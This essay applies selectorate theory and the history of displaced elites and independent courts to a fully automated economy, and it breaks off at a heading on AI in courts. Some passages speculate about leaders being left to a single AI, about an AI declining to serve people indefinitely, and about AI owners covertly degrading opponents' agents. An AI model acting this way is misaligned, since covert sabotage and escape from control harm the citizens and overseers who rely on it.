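A ruler who has replaced his soldiers and clerks with machines still depends on at least the people who run them. *The Logic of Political Survival*, a 2003 book by the political scientists Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, Alastair Smith, Randolph Siverson and James Morrow, offers a theory of what he must give them. Every ruler needs a *winning coalition* (W), the smallest group of people whose support is enough to keep him in office. He draws it from the *selectorate* (S), everyone with an institutional say in choosing the leader. In a democracy the selectorate is roughly the electorate, and the coalition can be close to half of it. In Saddam Hussein's Iraq every adult could vote, so the selectorate was large, but Hussein needed only the Republican Guard and his own clan.

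Suppose a ruler has 100 million a year to spend on keeping supporters. He can pay 1,000 of them 100,000 each, or ten of them 10 million each. If he needs ten million supporters, each gets only 10, and they would probably prefer that he spend the money on a hospital. This is why *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders*, an earlier paper by the same authors, predicts that leaders with large coalitions concentrate on effective public policy, while leaders with small ones look after their supporters and neglect everyone else.

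### Why supporters stay loyal

A supporter who helps a rival into office can't be sure that the rival will keep him on. When the coalition is small relative to the selectorate (a low W/S), he is easier to replace, so he is more loyal to the current ruler.

The table works this out for a coalition of 1,000. It assumes that a rival spends the whole 100 million in his first year on the people who bring him to power. After that he picks his coalition at random from the selectorate and pays its members what the old ruler paid. Supporters value each year's income at 90 per cent of the previous year's. (The numbers are illustrative, and the published model is more complicated.)

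| People in the selectorate | Chance of a place under the rival | Yearly pay that keeps a supporter loyal | Left for the ruler |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100% | 100,000 | 0 |
| 1,250 | 80% | 35,700 | 64 million |
| 2,000 | 50% | 18,200 | 82 million |
| 100,000 | 1% | 10,100 | 90 million |

A ruler is therefore best off with a small coalition and a large pool of people who would gladly join it. Autocrats are often in this position. According to an Independent Institute review of the book, they stay in office roughly twice as long as democratic leaders, even though they seem to give their countries less peace and prosperity.

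Automation would shrink the coalition a ruler has to pay, but it might also shrink the pool he can draw it from, which would let each member demand more. Suppose a ruler needs ten people to operate the AI systems that run his army and tax office. If 1,000 people could do the job, each operator will stay loyal for about 1 million a year. If only those ten know how to do it, any rival would need the same ten, so each can demand 10 million, leaving the ruler with nothing.

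Very small coalitions are also fragile. A ruler who pays 1,000 supporters 100,000 each can cover fifty betrayals by hiring fifty more, which costs 5 million. A ruler who pays ten operators 10 million each has to spend another 10 million to cover a single betrayal, if he can find an eleventh operator. An operator who changes sides might also take the army with him, rather than the one rifle a guardsman would take. The ruler could require two operators to approve every important order so that neither could seize control alone, but then either could block him.

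Critics of the book have argued that its statistics don't separate the size of the coalition from the other things that make a country democratic, so the evidence for the theory is weaker than it first appeared. The theory also leaves little room for supporters who believe in their leader or are frightened of him. It is still useful here because it shows that a ruler's safety depends on whether he can replace the people he still needs, so needing fewer of them does not necessarily make him safer.

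A secure ruler with few supporters is bad for citizens, and may become worse over time. In *Political Life Cycles*, Melnick, Smith and Bueno de Mesquita (2023) found that leaders provide fewer public goods and freedoms the longer they are in power, and that private rewards, such as opportunities for corruption, make up a growing share of what they provide. These effects were smaller than the effect of coalition size.

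### Owners who capture the state

In an automated state, the owners of the AI would probably be the hardest people to replace. Carvalho thinks they could capture the state by gradually merging with it, and he calls the result the "AI complex". In his account, governments that want growth and fear falling behind China first exempt AI companies from the rules on land use, energy, copyright and data protection that slow them down. Then they help finance the companies, limit competition among them and guard their models against foreign spies. He saw an early sign of governments picking winners in Stargate, a $500 billion joint venture to build AI infrastructure, which OpenAI and its partners announced at the White House in January 2025.

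With the state behind them, the companies can raise money cheaply and buy up power stations, chip makers and the firms that sell AI applications. A business that has dismissed its staff and rebuilt its operations around one company's AI has little choice but to pay when the price goes up. Economists call this the hold-up problem. A tax office or an army that had done the same would also face it.

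The owners would also have financial power over the government, because a state that has lost its income tax revenue has to bargain with the companies that still have profits to tax. Carvalho expects these companies to gain considerable influence over government spending. They might also punish opponents in ways that are hard to detect or prove, such as making an opponent's AI agents work slightly worse than everyone else's.

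In this scenario, every minister could keep his job. The owners become the part of the winning coalition that nobody can replace, and ministers who want to stay in office learn what the owners will accept.

The story depends on AI remaining expensive and hard to copy. Carvalho thought this had become less certain in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a capable model that anyone could download and said it had trained the model's predecessor for less than $6 million. If every country can run its own advanced AI, a threat to cut off access achieves little. The profits might then go to companies that build applications on the models. In the dotcom boom, investors expected Cisco, which made the internet's equipment, to become enormously profitable, but Google, Facebook and Amazon eventually captured most of the gains. A government might also restrict cheap AI on security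 grounds, and would then be protecting the companies that could later dominate it.

### Owners the state no longer needs

Borretti expects the opposite outcome. In *No-One Escapes the Permanent Underclass*, he pictures the automated economy as a pyramid. AI systems and robots do all the work at the base, the state, which controls armed force, is at the top, and a thin layer of shareholders is in between. The machines can run the companies without the shareholders, and the state can instruct the machines directly.

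Then a war begins and the government wants the shareholders' factories. The shareholders go to court, but they have no army, and their ownership consists of legal claims that the state enforces. The government arrests them and takes their shares. Generals and members of Congress replace the board of an arms manufacturer, and the AI that runs the company keeps building missiles.

States today have a good reason not to seize private wealth, because people who expect to lose what they build will build less. Borretti replies that an obedient AI works just as hard after its owner has lost everything. He recognises that the main disagreement is about how much political power the rich have. People who think the rich already control the government will find his story implausible, since it requires the government to act against them.

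Wartime history only partly supports him. Carvalho points out that governments took control of factories in major wars, and Henry Ford's company switched from making cars to bombers. But the American government got its bombers from Ford largely through contracts, and the Ford family still owned the company when the war ended. Borretti could answer that the government needed Ford's managers and workers in a way it would not need an AI company's shareholders.

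A bigger gap is that the argument assumes AI will obey whoever legally owns it. The people who built a system might have trained it to favour them, or might be able to switch it off from another country. An owner who expected a government to seize his company would have good reason to prepare for it. Governments other than those of the United States and China could mostly seize only the data centres that the leading companies run on their territory, not the companies themselves.

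If both arguments are partly right, the outcome may depend on timing. Owners are strongest while the state still needs their engineers to maintain and improve the systems. Once AI can do that work too, the owners' bargaining position looks much more like the dockers', so owners who understand this would want to capture the state early.

### Leaders the machines no longer need

Borretti doesn't think the generals would keep their new seats on the board for long. In a government of people and machines, the people are the slowest part. They sleep for eight hours and have a small fraction of the AI systems' knowledge. If an attack came at night, an AI could organise the counter-attack before anyone had woken the president. States that leave more decisions to machines would therefore defeat states that leave fewer, and over time the surviving states would be those that had removed people from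 every important decision. Presidents and ministers might remain, but they would choose from options written by the AI, which would be able to predict their choice.

In coalition theory, such a president has a winning coalition with one member, the AI. He can't threaten to replace it, because nobody else can do the work, and he can't buy its loyalty with a palace or an oil concession. He is more secure than any past ruler as long as it reliably obeys him, but he has no fallback if it doesn't.

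One objection is that open societies have generally outcompeted dictatorships, so a democracy in which people and AI worked together might beat a state run entirely by machines. Borretti answers that every government so far has consisted of humans with roughly similar abilities. He writes that if some apes formed a democracy and some humans a dictatorship, the humans would win anyway.

Borretti's argument works best for decisions that have to be fast. An air-defence system is less effective if it has to wait for a minister. It is much less clear that a state gains an advantage by letting a machine decide whether to go to war, which provinces are worth defending or when to make peace, since governments usually have days or months for these decisions. The process also depends on the slower side losing a great many contests. The great powers have not fought a full-scale war with one another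 since 1945, partly because of nuclear weapons, and they might agree to leave some decisions to humans. Even without a war, competition could still push governments to hand decisions to machines if each feared how it would fare in one.

Making AI obedient would not fully answer his objection. He doubts that a vastly superior mind would remain content to serve people forever, and says that even if it did, people would be at the mercy of something they could no longer resist. A ruler might reasonably mind this dependence less than his subjects do, since kings have always lived near guards who could kill them.

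### New fortunes and old ones

Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, describes a third way for today's elite to lose its place, besides capture and confiscation. Its members might keep everything they own but become unimportant because the economy grows in places where they own little.

Millidge's model is the landed aristocracy during the Industrial Revolution. Landowners began with most of the capital, which industry needed a lot of, and they controlled the political system. Yet as capital changed from land to factories, mines and railways, most of the growth went to new companies that nobody could reliably pick in advance. Landowners who leased a site to a factory couldn't tell how much it was worth to the manufacturer, so they charged the going rate and the manufacturer kept the rest of the value. Even now, he points out, an investor who buys a share of every large listed company misses most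 start-ups.

Small losses of this kind add up. Suppose the economy keeps doubling. At each doubling, existing owners of capital get a certain share of the new wealth, divided in proportion to what they have, and newcomers get the rest. The people who owned everything at the start would end with the following shares.

| Share of new wealth going to existing owners | Original owners' share after 5 doublings | Original owners' share after 10 doublings |
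|---|---|---|
| 99% | 98% | 95% |
| 90% | 77% | 60% |
| 50% | 24% | 6% |

Millidge thinks the true figure for existing owners is probably below 50 per cent. After ten doublings in the last row, the original owners would be about 58 times as rich but would own only about 6 per cent of an economy they once owned completely. Something similar may have happened to many aristocratic families, whose descendants have antibiotics and air travel, which their ancestors lacked, but no longer have a say in who becomes prime minister.

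In Millidge's scenario the newcomers are eventually AI systems, which accumulate their own capital. Even before that happens, ownership might matter less than it seems, because a company's managers usually know far more about it than its shareholders do and have more control over it. AI managers that think faster than any shareholder and can coordinate with one another would increase both advantages. A minister in charge of an automated department would have the same problem as the shareholders.

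Rudolf Laine, who co-wrote *The Intelligence Curse*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion in an earlier essay under the name L Rudolf L. He thinks existing money will matter more after AI replaces labour, and that those who have it could keep their advantage permanently. At present, talent is hard to buy, because rich people are often bad at recognising it and the most talented people often care about something other than pay. Jeff Bezos founded the rocket company Blue Origin two years before Elon Musk founded SpaceX, and for most of its history Blue Origin had much more money, but SpaceX has been far more successful. If the best engineer is an AI system, anyone who can afford the computers can have a thousand copies of it, and an ambitious outsider would have nothing to offer that a rich incumbent couldn't buy.

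Laine expects political office to keep its value as well. People probably want human politicians, and politicians write the rules about which jobs machines may do. He cites Walter Scheidel's history of inequality, *The Great Leveler*, which attributes the large past reductions in inequality to total war, revolution, state collapse and epidemics. If AI made the first three less likely, the people at the top when it arrived might stay there indefinitely, and someone in a later generation might owe a high position to an uncle who had worked at OpenAI.

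The two essays differ mainly on whether AI will work faithfully for whoever pays for it. The aristocrats lost ground because the manufacturers were other people, with ambitions of their own. If landowners could have hired perfectly loyal manufacturers, industry would have made the aristocracy stronger. Millidge's AI newcomers would also need to own property. No legal system currently allows this, and an elite that wanted to keep its place would be foolish to change that. But Millidge's argument about human newcomers still holds, because one rich owner may understand the new economy sooner than another. Laine's argument is therefore a better reason to expect the rich to keep their place as a class than to expect any particular rich person to do so.

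### Samurai, landowners and planters

Several elites have lost the military or economic basis of their power. None of them faced machines that could do everything, but their histories give some idea of how much of its position an elite can keep after such a loss.

The samurai of Japan were hereditary warriors who had ruled the country for centuries. A new government took power in the Meiji Restoration of 1868 and soon stopped needing them. In January 1873 it made all healthy men liable for three years of military service, whatever their status, and in 1876 it banned the carrying of swords in public, as Cohen recounts in *Why Did Japan Abolish the Samurai Class During the Meiji Restoration?* It also replaced the samurai's stipends with government bonds, which left some with as little as a quarter of their old yearly income. Some samurai rebelled, but an army of conscripts with modern rifles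 and artillery defeated them.

The men who did this were mostly fairly low-ranking samurai themselves. They gained far more from running a modern state than they lost in stipends. Members of an elite have different interests, and some may gain a lot by abolishing the others' positions. Ministers or generals who automate the state could benefit in the same way.

Some of Japan's old ruling families returned to government after their class had lost power. Matsumoto and Okazaki (2017), in *Mobility and Continuity of Political Elites over Phases of Regime Change*, traced the fathers of 2,980 members of Japan's government elite after 1868. Few in the early years were sons of the old regime's elite, but the proportion rose again once the new regime was established. The proportion with commoner fathers rose throughout. Since both proportions rose, another group's must have fallen, presumably that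 of the sons of ordinary samurai, who had led the revolution. The old elite's sons had lost their inherited right to govern, but they may still have had better schooling and connections than most of their competitors.

British landowners lost their position much more slowly. In the early 1870s a few thousand families owned most of the country's land and supplied most of its cabinet ministers. Railways and steamships then brought in cheap American grain, and by the mid-1890s the price of wheat had fallen by more than half. Rents fell too, and many families eventually sold their estates. Their political power lasted longer than the income that had supported it. Lord Salisbury, from one of the great landed families, was prime minister until 1902. The House of Lords kept its veto over legislation until 1911, and hereditary peers could sit there by right until 1999.

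Some of these families are still extremely rich, especially those whose land was in London or had coal under it. Others married into wealth, as the Duke of Marlborough did in 1895 with the American heiress Consuelo Vanderbilt. Today's dukes give too rosy a picture, though, because families that lost everything no longer stand out. The decline was too slow to matter to an individual politician in 1875, who could expect to die in office or at least in comfort. Rulers could not count on as much time if AI changed the economy in ten years instead of a hundred.

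Planters in the American South lost their wealth much more suddenly. Before the Civil War, about half of the region's wealth was property in enslaved people, although only 21 per cent of white households owned any. Emancipation abolished that property, almost everywhere without compensating the owners. From 1860 to 1870, the wealth of white Southern households fell by 38 per cent at the median and 75 per cent at the 90th percentile.

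Ager, Boustan and Eriksson (2021), in *The Intergenerational Effects of a Large Wealth Shock*, used census records to compare white families that had been equally wealthy in 1860 but had held different shares of their wealth in enslaved people. The families with larger shares were poorer than the others by 1870, but their sons had almost caught up by 1900, and their grandsons had fully caught up by 1940.

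The reasons are less certain. In a longer 2019 version of the study, Ager and colleagues think it unlikely that the families simply had better business skills, because the comparison families had been just as rich, and slaveholders' sons recovered in both towns and countryside and from both small and large holdings. Social connections fit the evidence better. Slaveholders' sons tended to marry into other slaveholding families that had lost less, and such connections helped them move into trade, manufacturing and office work.

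The planters' families recovered their place relative to other white Southerners. But Southerners had at least 50 per cent less wealth in 1870 than Northerners who had been equally rich in 1860. About a quarter of that loss passed to the sons and a tenth to the grandsons.

Most of them also still had their land in 1866, by which time the chance of land reform had gone, although land prices in the Deep South had fallen by 60 per cent by 1870. The land was useful because they could still find people to work it, partly through vagrancy laws and laws against luring workers away, which made it harder for freed people to leave. A shareholder who loses his shares in Borretti's war might still have his friends, but he would have no second asset comparable to the land.

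### Replacing lost power

The planters' use of the law fits a more general theory. *Persistence of Power, Elites, and Institutions* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2008) models an elite that loses formal power but can invest in actual power, for example by lobbying, bribing or hiring armed men. Losing formal power gives the elite a reason to invest more, which can offset part or all of the loss.

A simplified example shows how an elite could cancel all of the advantage that democracy gives its opponents. Suppose the elite finds it worthwhile to buy influence until it is 10 units ahead. Democracy then gives its opponents 5 more units. If the cost of influence and the benefit of being ahead are unchanged, the elite buys 5 more units and is 10 ahead again. It is somewhat poorer, but policy does not change. Acemoglu and Robinson call one version of this outcome "captured democracy", in which elections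 continue while economic institutions go on favouring the elite.

After the Civil War, Black men in the South won the vote, and some won office. White Southerners responded with terror and new laws. By the early twentieth century, the Southern states had in practice taken the vote from most Black citizens, even though the constitutional amendment protecting it was still in force.

In an automated country, the owners of AI would be much better at this than anyone else. If a government taxed or regulated them, they would have the money to invest in getting their way, and each would have a large stake in the result. Citizens would have their votes but little to invest. The theory therefore supports Carvalho's account more than Borretti's, unless a government takes the owners' money before they can use it.

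Politicians who lost power would have fewer options, since a minister's power comes mostly from his office. He might afterwards have contacts and secrets to sell, or a following among the voters. A minister who foresaw this would try to get shares in AI companies, or some personal control over the government's systems, while he could still ask for them.

### Professionals with nothing to do

Rulers may also face a challenge from people who had expected to join them. Peter Turchin, who studies why societies become unstable, argues that poverty alone does not bring down governments. Discontented people need leaders, who usually come from what he calls the counter-elite, educated and ambitious people who have failed to get the positions they trained for. He thinks AI could create many of them because, unlike earlier machines, it threatens the jobs of people with advanced degrees.

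Turchin worries most about lawyers. He says that societies with too many frustrated would-be leaders have usually ended in revolution or civil war. Robespierre, Lenin and Castro all trained in the law, as did Lincoln and Gandhi. America had 1.5 lawyers per 1,000 people in 1970 and about 4 by 2010. New law graduates have split into two groups, with about a quarter starting on salaries around $190,000 and about half on around $60,000, many of them with heavy debts. Turchin was writing soon after ChatGPT appeared, when Goldman Sachs had estimated that AI could automate 44 per cent of legal work.

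A list of lawyers who led revolutions is poor evidence, since lawyers are common in every kind of politics, including the kind that keeps governments in place. Turchin concedes that the number of Americans at the most rebellious ages is now falling, though he doesn't consider age the most important factor. He thinks policy could also reduce the danger, and points to the Progressive and New Deal eras, when American reformers dealt with similar pressures without a revolution.

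Still, he identifies an early danger to rulers that the other three leave out. Professionals would be displaced while the state still employed plenty of people, many of whom had been to university with them. A movement led by these professionals could win over officials and officers whom a crowd of strangers could not. Ten or twenty years later, there might be nobody left inside the government to win over. A cautious ruler would so have good reason to keep paying lawyers and officials for a while after he stopped needing their work.

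## Why rulers obey courts

Judges can order a president out of office, but they have neither soldiers to remove him nor money to hire them. In *The Functions of Courts in Authoritarian Politics*, Ginsburg and Moustafa quote two justices of the Philippine Supreme Court who acknowledged in 1973, after Ferdinand Marcos had declared martial law, that "no judicial dictum can prevail against" a government that takes power by force.

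Some rulers remove judges who oppose them. Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, dismissed more than 200 judicial officials in 1969. Yet when South Korea's Constitutional Court removed Yoon in 2025, he left office. *Judicial independence* is judges' ability to rule against the powerful without being removed, punished or ignored. It lasts only where rulers have a reason to tolerate it. Scholars have proposed four main reasons, and full automation could weaken all of them.

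### Reassuring investors

A ruler who can seize anything has trouble borrowing. Suppose lenders accept 5 per cent interest from a safe borrower. If they think a ruler has a one-in-ten chance of repaying nothing, they need nearly 17 per cent from him to expect the same return. Judges whom he can't overrule make his promises more believable, so he can borrow at a lower rate.

North and Weingast (1989), in *Constitutions and Commitment*, use this idea to explain events in seventeenth-century England. In 1617 James I borrowed almost £100,000 for one year, and his lenders did not get it back until 1628. He and his son Charles I both dismissed chief justices who ruled against them. In 1640 Charles's government seized £130,000 of bullion that merchants had stored in the Tower of London.

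After the Glorious Revolution of 1688, when William and Mary replaced James II, judges kept their posts unless they committed a crime or both houses of Parliament voted to remove them. Parliament also gained control of taxes and the right to check how the king spent the money. Government debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697. Even so, the interest rate on long-term loans fell from 14 per cent in the early 1690s to 3 per cent in the 1730s.

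Other economists doubt that the revolution deserves the credit. Sussman and Yafeh (2006), in *Institutional reforms, financial development and sovereign debt Britain 1690-1790*, found that Britain's interest rates stayed high and volatile for four decades after 1688, and were no lower than those paid by European countries that protected property less well. Murrell (2009), in *Design and Evolution in Institutional Development*, looked for sudden shifts in more than fifty social and economic data series and found that change was under way well before 1688. He argues that the clauses of the Bill of Rights of 1689 either were already law in practice or did not last. Parliament had already abolished the king's own courts, which let him bypass the ordinary judges, in 1641.

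These criticisms count more against the claim that one reform transformed England than against the claim that lenders value independent judges. But a king at war would hardly have accepted independent judges just to get cheaper loans forty years later.

Egypt is a clearer case, because some of the people involved later explained their motives. Moustafa (2003), in *Law versus the State*, describes how Nasser's government nationalised almost the entire private sector in the early 1960s. His successor, Anwar Sadat, passed laws promising not to do it again, but investors knew he could change those laws whenever he liked. Foreign direct investment came to only $442 million over the 1970s, and most of it went into services and tourism, where investors had less to lose. By 1979 debt payments were taking 51 per cent of Egypt's export earnings. That year Sadat created a Supreme Constitutional Court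 whose judges he could not dismiss and who, in practice, chose new colleagues themselves. Mustafa Khalil, the prime minister at the time, told Moustafa that Sadat mainly wanted to give investors guarantees.

The court protected property, but it also struck down national election laws in 1987 and 1990, which forced early elections. By 1995, ten of Egypt's 13 opposition parties owed their legal existence to this court or to the administrative courts. Sadat had made the judges independent for the sake of investors, but they were also protecting people who had nothing to invest. They were still careful, upholding the emergency security courts and never ruling on whether the government could send civilians to military courts. In 2001, the informal custom that had kept the president from choosing the chief justice broke down.

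Other rulers have reassured investors without taking this risk. Moustafa (2014), in *Law and Courts in Authoritarian Regimes*, cites the argument, from research on Sudan, that a government can offer investors international arbitration while leaving its own judges weak. Singapore's government has promoted a market economy while using the law to hold down the opposition.

Automation would make seizure more tempting. Suppose the ruler of the invented economy can either keep taxing all income at 25 per cent or seize the owners' capital, keep all the profits and go on taxing wages. The table shows the total value of his revenue, again counting each year's income as worth 90 per cent of the previous year's.

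| | Keep taxing | Seize, and output falls by 70% from the second year | Seize, and output does not fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before automation | 250 | 204 | 550 |
| After automation | 250 | 356 | 963 |

Before automation, seizure is a mistake if it later reduces output by more than about 61 per cent. After automation, it is a mistake only if output falls by more than 82 per cent, because nearly all income is then profit. Borretti argues in *No-One Escapes the Permanent Underclass* that the machines would keep working for whoever seized them, in which case output might not fall at all.

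According to North and Weingast, medieval kings usually repaid their debts, but several seized their lenders' wealth once a more plentiful source of money appeared. Edward I of England, for example, confiscated the wealth of the Jews after Italian merchants had begun operating on a larger scale. Ginsburg and Moustafa similarly argue that the rulers of resource-rich states such as Saudi Arabia and Myanmar can fund their governments without courts that investors trust.

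The investment motive would probably last longest in countries that have to buy their AI from abroad, because foreign suppliers can refuse to come. But those suppliers might prefer arbitration in another country, which would not help local citizens. Borretti also accepts that an economy in which people work alongside AI might outperform one run by AI alone, in which case rulers would still have a reason to reassure people.

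### Insurance against losing office

Politicians may also want independent judges to protect them after they lose an election. This idea goes back to *The Puzzling (In)Dependence of Courts* (Ramseyer 1994), which argued that politicians leave judges alone if they expect elections to continue and expect to lose some of them. American parties take turns in office and mostly accept independent federal judges. Japan's Liberal Democratic Party won election after election for decades and, in Ramseyer's view, kept its judges under much closer control.

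Tom Ginsburg applied the idea to constitutional courts, most fully in his 2003 book *Judicial Review in New Democracies*. In *Economic Analysis and the Design of Constitutional Courts*, he predicts that politicians will create stronger courts when they are less certain who will hold power next.

South Korea is one of Ginsburg's main cases. In the early 1970s its military ruler, Park Chung-hee, fired the judges who had voted to strike down a law. By 1987 mass protests had forced the regime to negotiate a new constitution with the opposition, and neither side could be sure of winning the presidency. They agreed on a court of nine judges, three nominated by the president, three by the National Assembly and three by the Supreme Court. Ginsburg (2002), in *Constitutional Courts in New Democracies*, says most observers expected little of the court, but it struck down a law in its first case. The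 same court later removed Yoon from office.

Ginsburg and Mila Versteeg later tested rival theories of why countries let courts review laws, using data from 204 countries between 1781 and 2011. *Why Do Countries Adopt Constitutional Review?* finds that domestic electoral politics drove adoption, and finds no general evidence that new ideas or the example of other countries did. But a government can adopt judicial review without intending to obey the judges. Moustafa reviews research on Russia's regions, which found that only regions with concentrated power set up their own constitutional courts, and that governors used these courts to entrench themselves.

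The value of the insurance depends on how much a politician could lose, as well as on how likely he is to lose office. Suppose that to obey the court, a government must give up policies worth 5 to it over its term. Suppose also that its leaders would lose 40 if they left office without the court's protection, because the winners could jail them and take their property. Obeying the court is then worthwhile if they have more than a 12.5 per cent chance of losing office. If the winners would command an army that never refused an order, the leaders might lose 400 instead, and obeying would be worthwhile at any chance of more than 1.25 per cent.

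So automation could make politicians value independent courts more, at least while elections remain uncertain. But leaders might decide that losing had become too dangerous and cancel the election, and obedient machines would make that easier. The insurance also works only if the next government obeys the court, which it has little reason to do if it never expects to need the court itself. This motive therefore lasts only while governments can still lose power.

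### Telling people when to resist

A ruling can also matter because of how citizens respond when a ruler ignores it. Weingast (1997), in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*, treats the defence of rights as a coordination problem. Citizens could stop a ruler who abused them if they acted together, but each group has to guess whether the others will act.

Suppose a ruler takes 10 from one of two groups. Resisting costs each group 2 and succeeds only if both resist. The group he robbed should resist if it thinks the other has more than a 20 per cent chance of joining in. The other group has lost nothing so far, and the ruler may be sharing the money with it, so it has less reason to resist. The groups may also disagree about whether he has done anything wrong. When a court publicly rules that he has broken the rules, both groups hear it at the same moment, and each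 knows that the other has heard it too. The judges then don't need an army if enough people treat their ruling as the signal to act.

James II could act against his opponents only while they were divided. In the 1680s the Crown rewrote the charters of English towns to shut out the Whigs, the party most opposed to the king. Only one of the 104 members of Parliament elected by the towns with new charters was a Whig. The king's Tory supporters tolerated this, but when James turned on them too, they helped the Whigs remove him. North and Weingast think later kings respected the new rules partly because Parliament had dethroned two of their predecessors and had set out what would justify doing it again.

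Pakistan is a more recent case in which the dispute was about the judges themselves. In 2007 General Pervez Musharraf tried to remove the chief justice, Iftikhar Chaudhry, who resisted with the support of the lawyers' associations. Musharraf then suspended the constitution and attacked the courts and the lawyers, as Ginsburg and Moustafa describe. He resigned in 2008. In March 2009, as protesters marched on the capital, a civilian government reinstated Chaudhry.

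After automation, judges could still give the signal, but people could do less in response. In the invented economy before automation, a general strike cut the state's revenue by 20 units, so a ruling that was certain to trigger one could deter any abuse worth less than 20 to the ruler. After automation, the same strike would cut revenue by 1.25 units, so the ruling could deter only abuses worth less than that.

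Crowds might still threaten the ruler, but much would depend on his army. North and Weingast think the opposition to Charles I would probably have failed if he had had a standing army like those of France and Spain. James II did have one in 1688, but several of his senior officers went over to William. A court ruling can help officers turn against a ruler by assuring them that refusing an order is legal. Machines would respond to a ruling only if their makers had built them to obey courts.

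Owners might keep this kind of protection after citizens lost it. If a government seized one AI company, the others would have reason to fear they were next, and a ruling against the seizure could be their signal to withdraw their services together.

### Courts that help autocrats govern

Even autocrats who face no elections and little resistance often keep courts open, because courts are useful to them. A dictator has trouble finding out what his officials are doing, since they control most of the information he gets and he has usually silenced the press. Citizens' lawsuits against officials give him another source of information. In 1988, China began setting up 1,400 administrative courts where people could challenge local officials' decisions. According to research Moustafa cites, plaintiffs won at least part of what they asked for in 40 per cent of cases.

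Courts can also make a government look legitimate, which reduces its need to rule by force. This works only if the judges sometimes rule against it. Ginsburg and Moustafa quote the historian E. P. Thompson, who wrote that law without visible independence "will mask nothing, legitimize nothing". Autocrats therefore accept some defeats, though usually on matters where losing does them little harm. In Franco's Spain the ordinary judges were fairly independent, but political cases went to special tribunals.

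A ruler would have less need to control officials if machines replaced them, since he could inspect a machine's records without waiting for someone to sue. He might still want complaints from citizens in case the system was making mistakes or somebody had tampered with it, but he could collect those complaints without letting a judge decide anything.

Legitimacy would also matter less to a ruler once force became easy to use. He might still want it for his reputation abroad. Japan reformed its legal system in the late nineteenth century partly because Western governments had used its supposed barbarism to justify unequal treaties.

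The most durable use of courts may be settling disputes among the powerful. In 1981 Chile's military government set up a constitutional tribunal that let the four branches of the armed forces resolve their differences. The few people who ran an automated state would still quarrel with one another and with the owners, and might prefer to let a judge decide rather than fight. Such a court could be fully independent and still be of no use to anyone else, though it might become useful to others later. The Chilean tribunal eventually ruled against the regime and helped prepare the return to democracy.

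### Property and public income

In an automated economy, owners would depend on the state's legal promise not to take their capital, while most other people would depend on its promise to keep paying them an income. Rulers would have more reasons to keep the promise to owners, at least at first. They would want owners to keep investing, politicians who owned shares would want property to be safe after they left office, and owners could retaliate together. Most of these reasons would disappear once the state no longer needed the owners, which is why Borretti expects it to expropriate them.

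People who live on public income have nothing to invest or withdraw. Their right to that income is also harder for a court to enforce. A government has to issue an order to take a factory, and judges can cancel that order, but it can cut the real value of an income by leaving the payment unchanged while prices rise. At 5 per cent inflation, a frozen payment loses about 39 per cent of its value in ten years.

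Courts would probably do better at correcting individual errors, such as a system wrongly refusing someone a payment. During Mexico's seven decades of one-party rule, the government encouraged citizens to challenge arbitrary decisions by individual officials through a procedure called *amparo*. Citizens could win these cases without threatening the underlying policy. A ruler might lose thousands of similar cases over a public income, accept the rulings, and still decide how much everyone received.

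### What protects pensioners

Some writers on AI think this is too pessimistic, because the law already protects people who produce nothing. Retired people live on pensions, savings and investments, and few worry that stronger people will take these away. Every individual is weak compared with everyone else combined, but most are safe because society maintains laws that protect them. On this view, such laws could also keep people secure in an automated economy, even if they were much weaker than the machines or the machines' owners.

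Courts have sometimes protected pensioners when a government badly needed the money. In 2009, during a severe financial crisis, Latvia cut pensions by 10 per cent, and by 70 per cent for pensioners who still had jobs. The Constitutional Court struck down the cuts that December, and the government repaid what it had withheld.

The reply is that pensioners owe their safety less to the law than to their own votes and to workers, who expect to grow old too. Even a weak individual belongs to a population that can strike, withhold taxes and vote governments out. Full automation would take most of that power from the whole population at once.

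American law offers a way to separate the two explanations. Ephram Nestor, an immigrant from Bulgaria, paid into Social Security for 19 years. In 1956 the government deported him because he had belonged to the Communist Party in the 1930s, and it stopped his pension. The Supreme Court upheld the loss of his pension in 1960 and said that workers have no accrued property right to their benefits. Since then Congress has been free to cut everyone's pension, but it has mostly left the benefits of retired people alone. Nestor had the same legal claim as other pensioners but no vote and few political allies. This suggests that politics has protected most American pensioners more than the courts have.

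A more sophisticated version of the optimistic argument is that the powerful need secure rights among themselves, and if they robbed the weakest group, everyone else would wonder who was next. This worry may restrain them when the line between the groups is unclear. But Edward I confiscated the wealth of England's Jews, and expelled them in 1290, without making Christian landowners fear for their estates. The line between people who own AI and people who live on public income could be just as clear.

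Elections would be the better protection while they lasted. Nearly every voter would depend on public income, so a party that proposed to cut it would struggle to win. The court cases that mattered most to people without leverage would then be about who could vote and who had won. A ruler who expected to lose an election would also have the most to gain from ignoring rulings in those cases.

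## What AI does in courts now

People without labour leverage would depend on courts to protect their votes and incomes, and AI already does some of the courts' work. Nearly all of it is *decision support*, in which a system summarises, predicts or drafts for a human judge who signs the decision. *Automated adjudication*, in which a system's output is binding and no human decides the case, is much rarer. The table ranks these uses of AI by how much of the work they leave to people.

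| What the system does | What people still do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Clerical help | Everything that bears directly on the outcome | Transcribing hearings and anonymising judgments in Estonia, in development in 2022 |
| Research and summaries | Weigh the arguments and write the ruling | Research memos in Riverside County, California, on trial in 2026 |
| Risk scores | Decide how much the score should count | COMPAS, in American bail, sentencing and parole decisions |
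| Draft rulings | Check, edit and sign | Los Angeles, on trial since February 2026 |
| Decisions open to human appeal | Hear the people who object | German payment orders for debts that nobody disputes |
| Final decisions | Nothing | No confirmed example in a court |

The former British justice secretary Robert Buckland points out in *AI, Judges and Judgement* that even clerical software, such as a program that allocates cases to judges, could indirectly influence the results. He cites a study of American asylum cases in which one judge granted asylum to 5 per cent of Colombian applicants and another to 88 per cent. With differences that large, whoever controlled the allocation could decide many cases by choosing the judge.

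COMPAS, the best-known risk score, estimates how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. In 2016 Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to consider the score in sentencing as long as it was not the determining factor, though it is hard for anyone but the judge to know whether it was.

Drafting tools also differ in whether the judge decides the case before using them. A University of Galway researcher describes two examples in Stuff. Frankfurt's district court tested a system called Frauke on air passengers' claims. It prepared passages of text from earlier rulings, which judges assembled into a judgment after making their decision, so it mainly saved them typing. Taiwan piloted a tool for cases of drink-driving and of helping fraudsters. It wrote the whole ruling, including the verdict, before the judge had to reach a decision, and the judge could issue it unchanged.

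### A motion in Los Angeles

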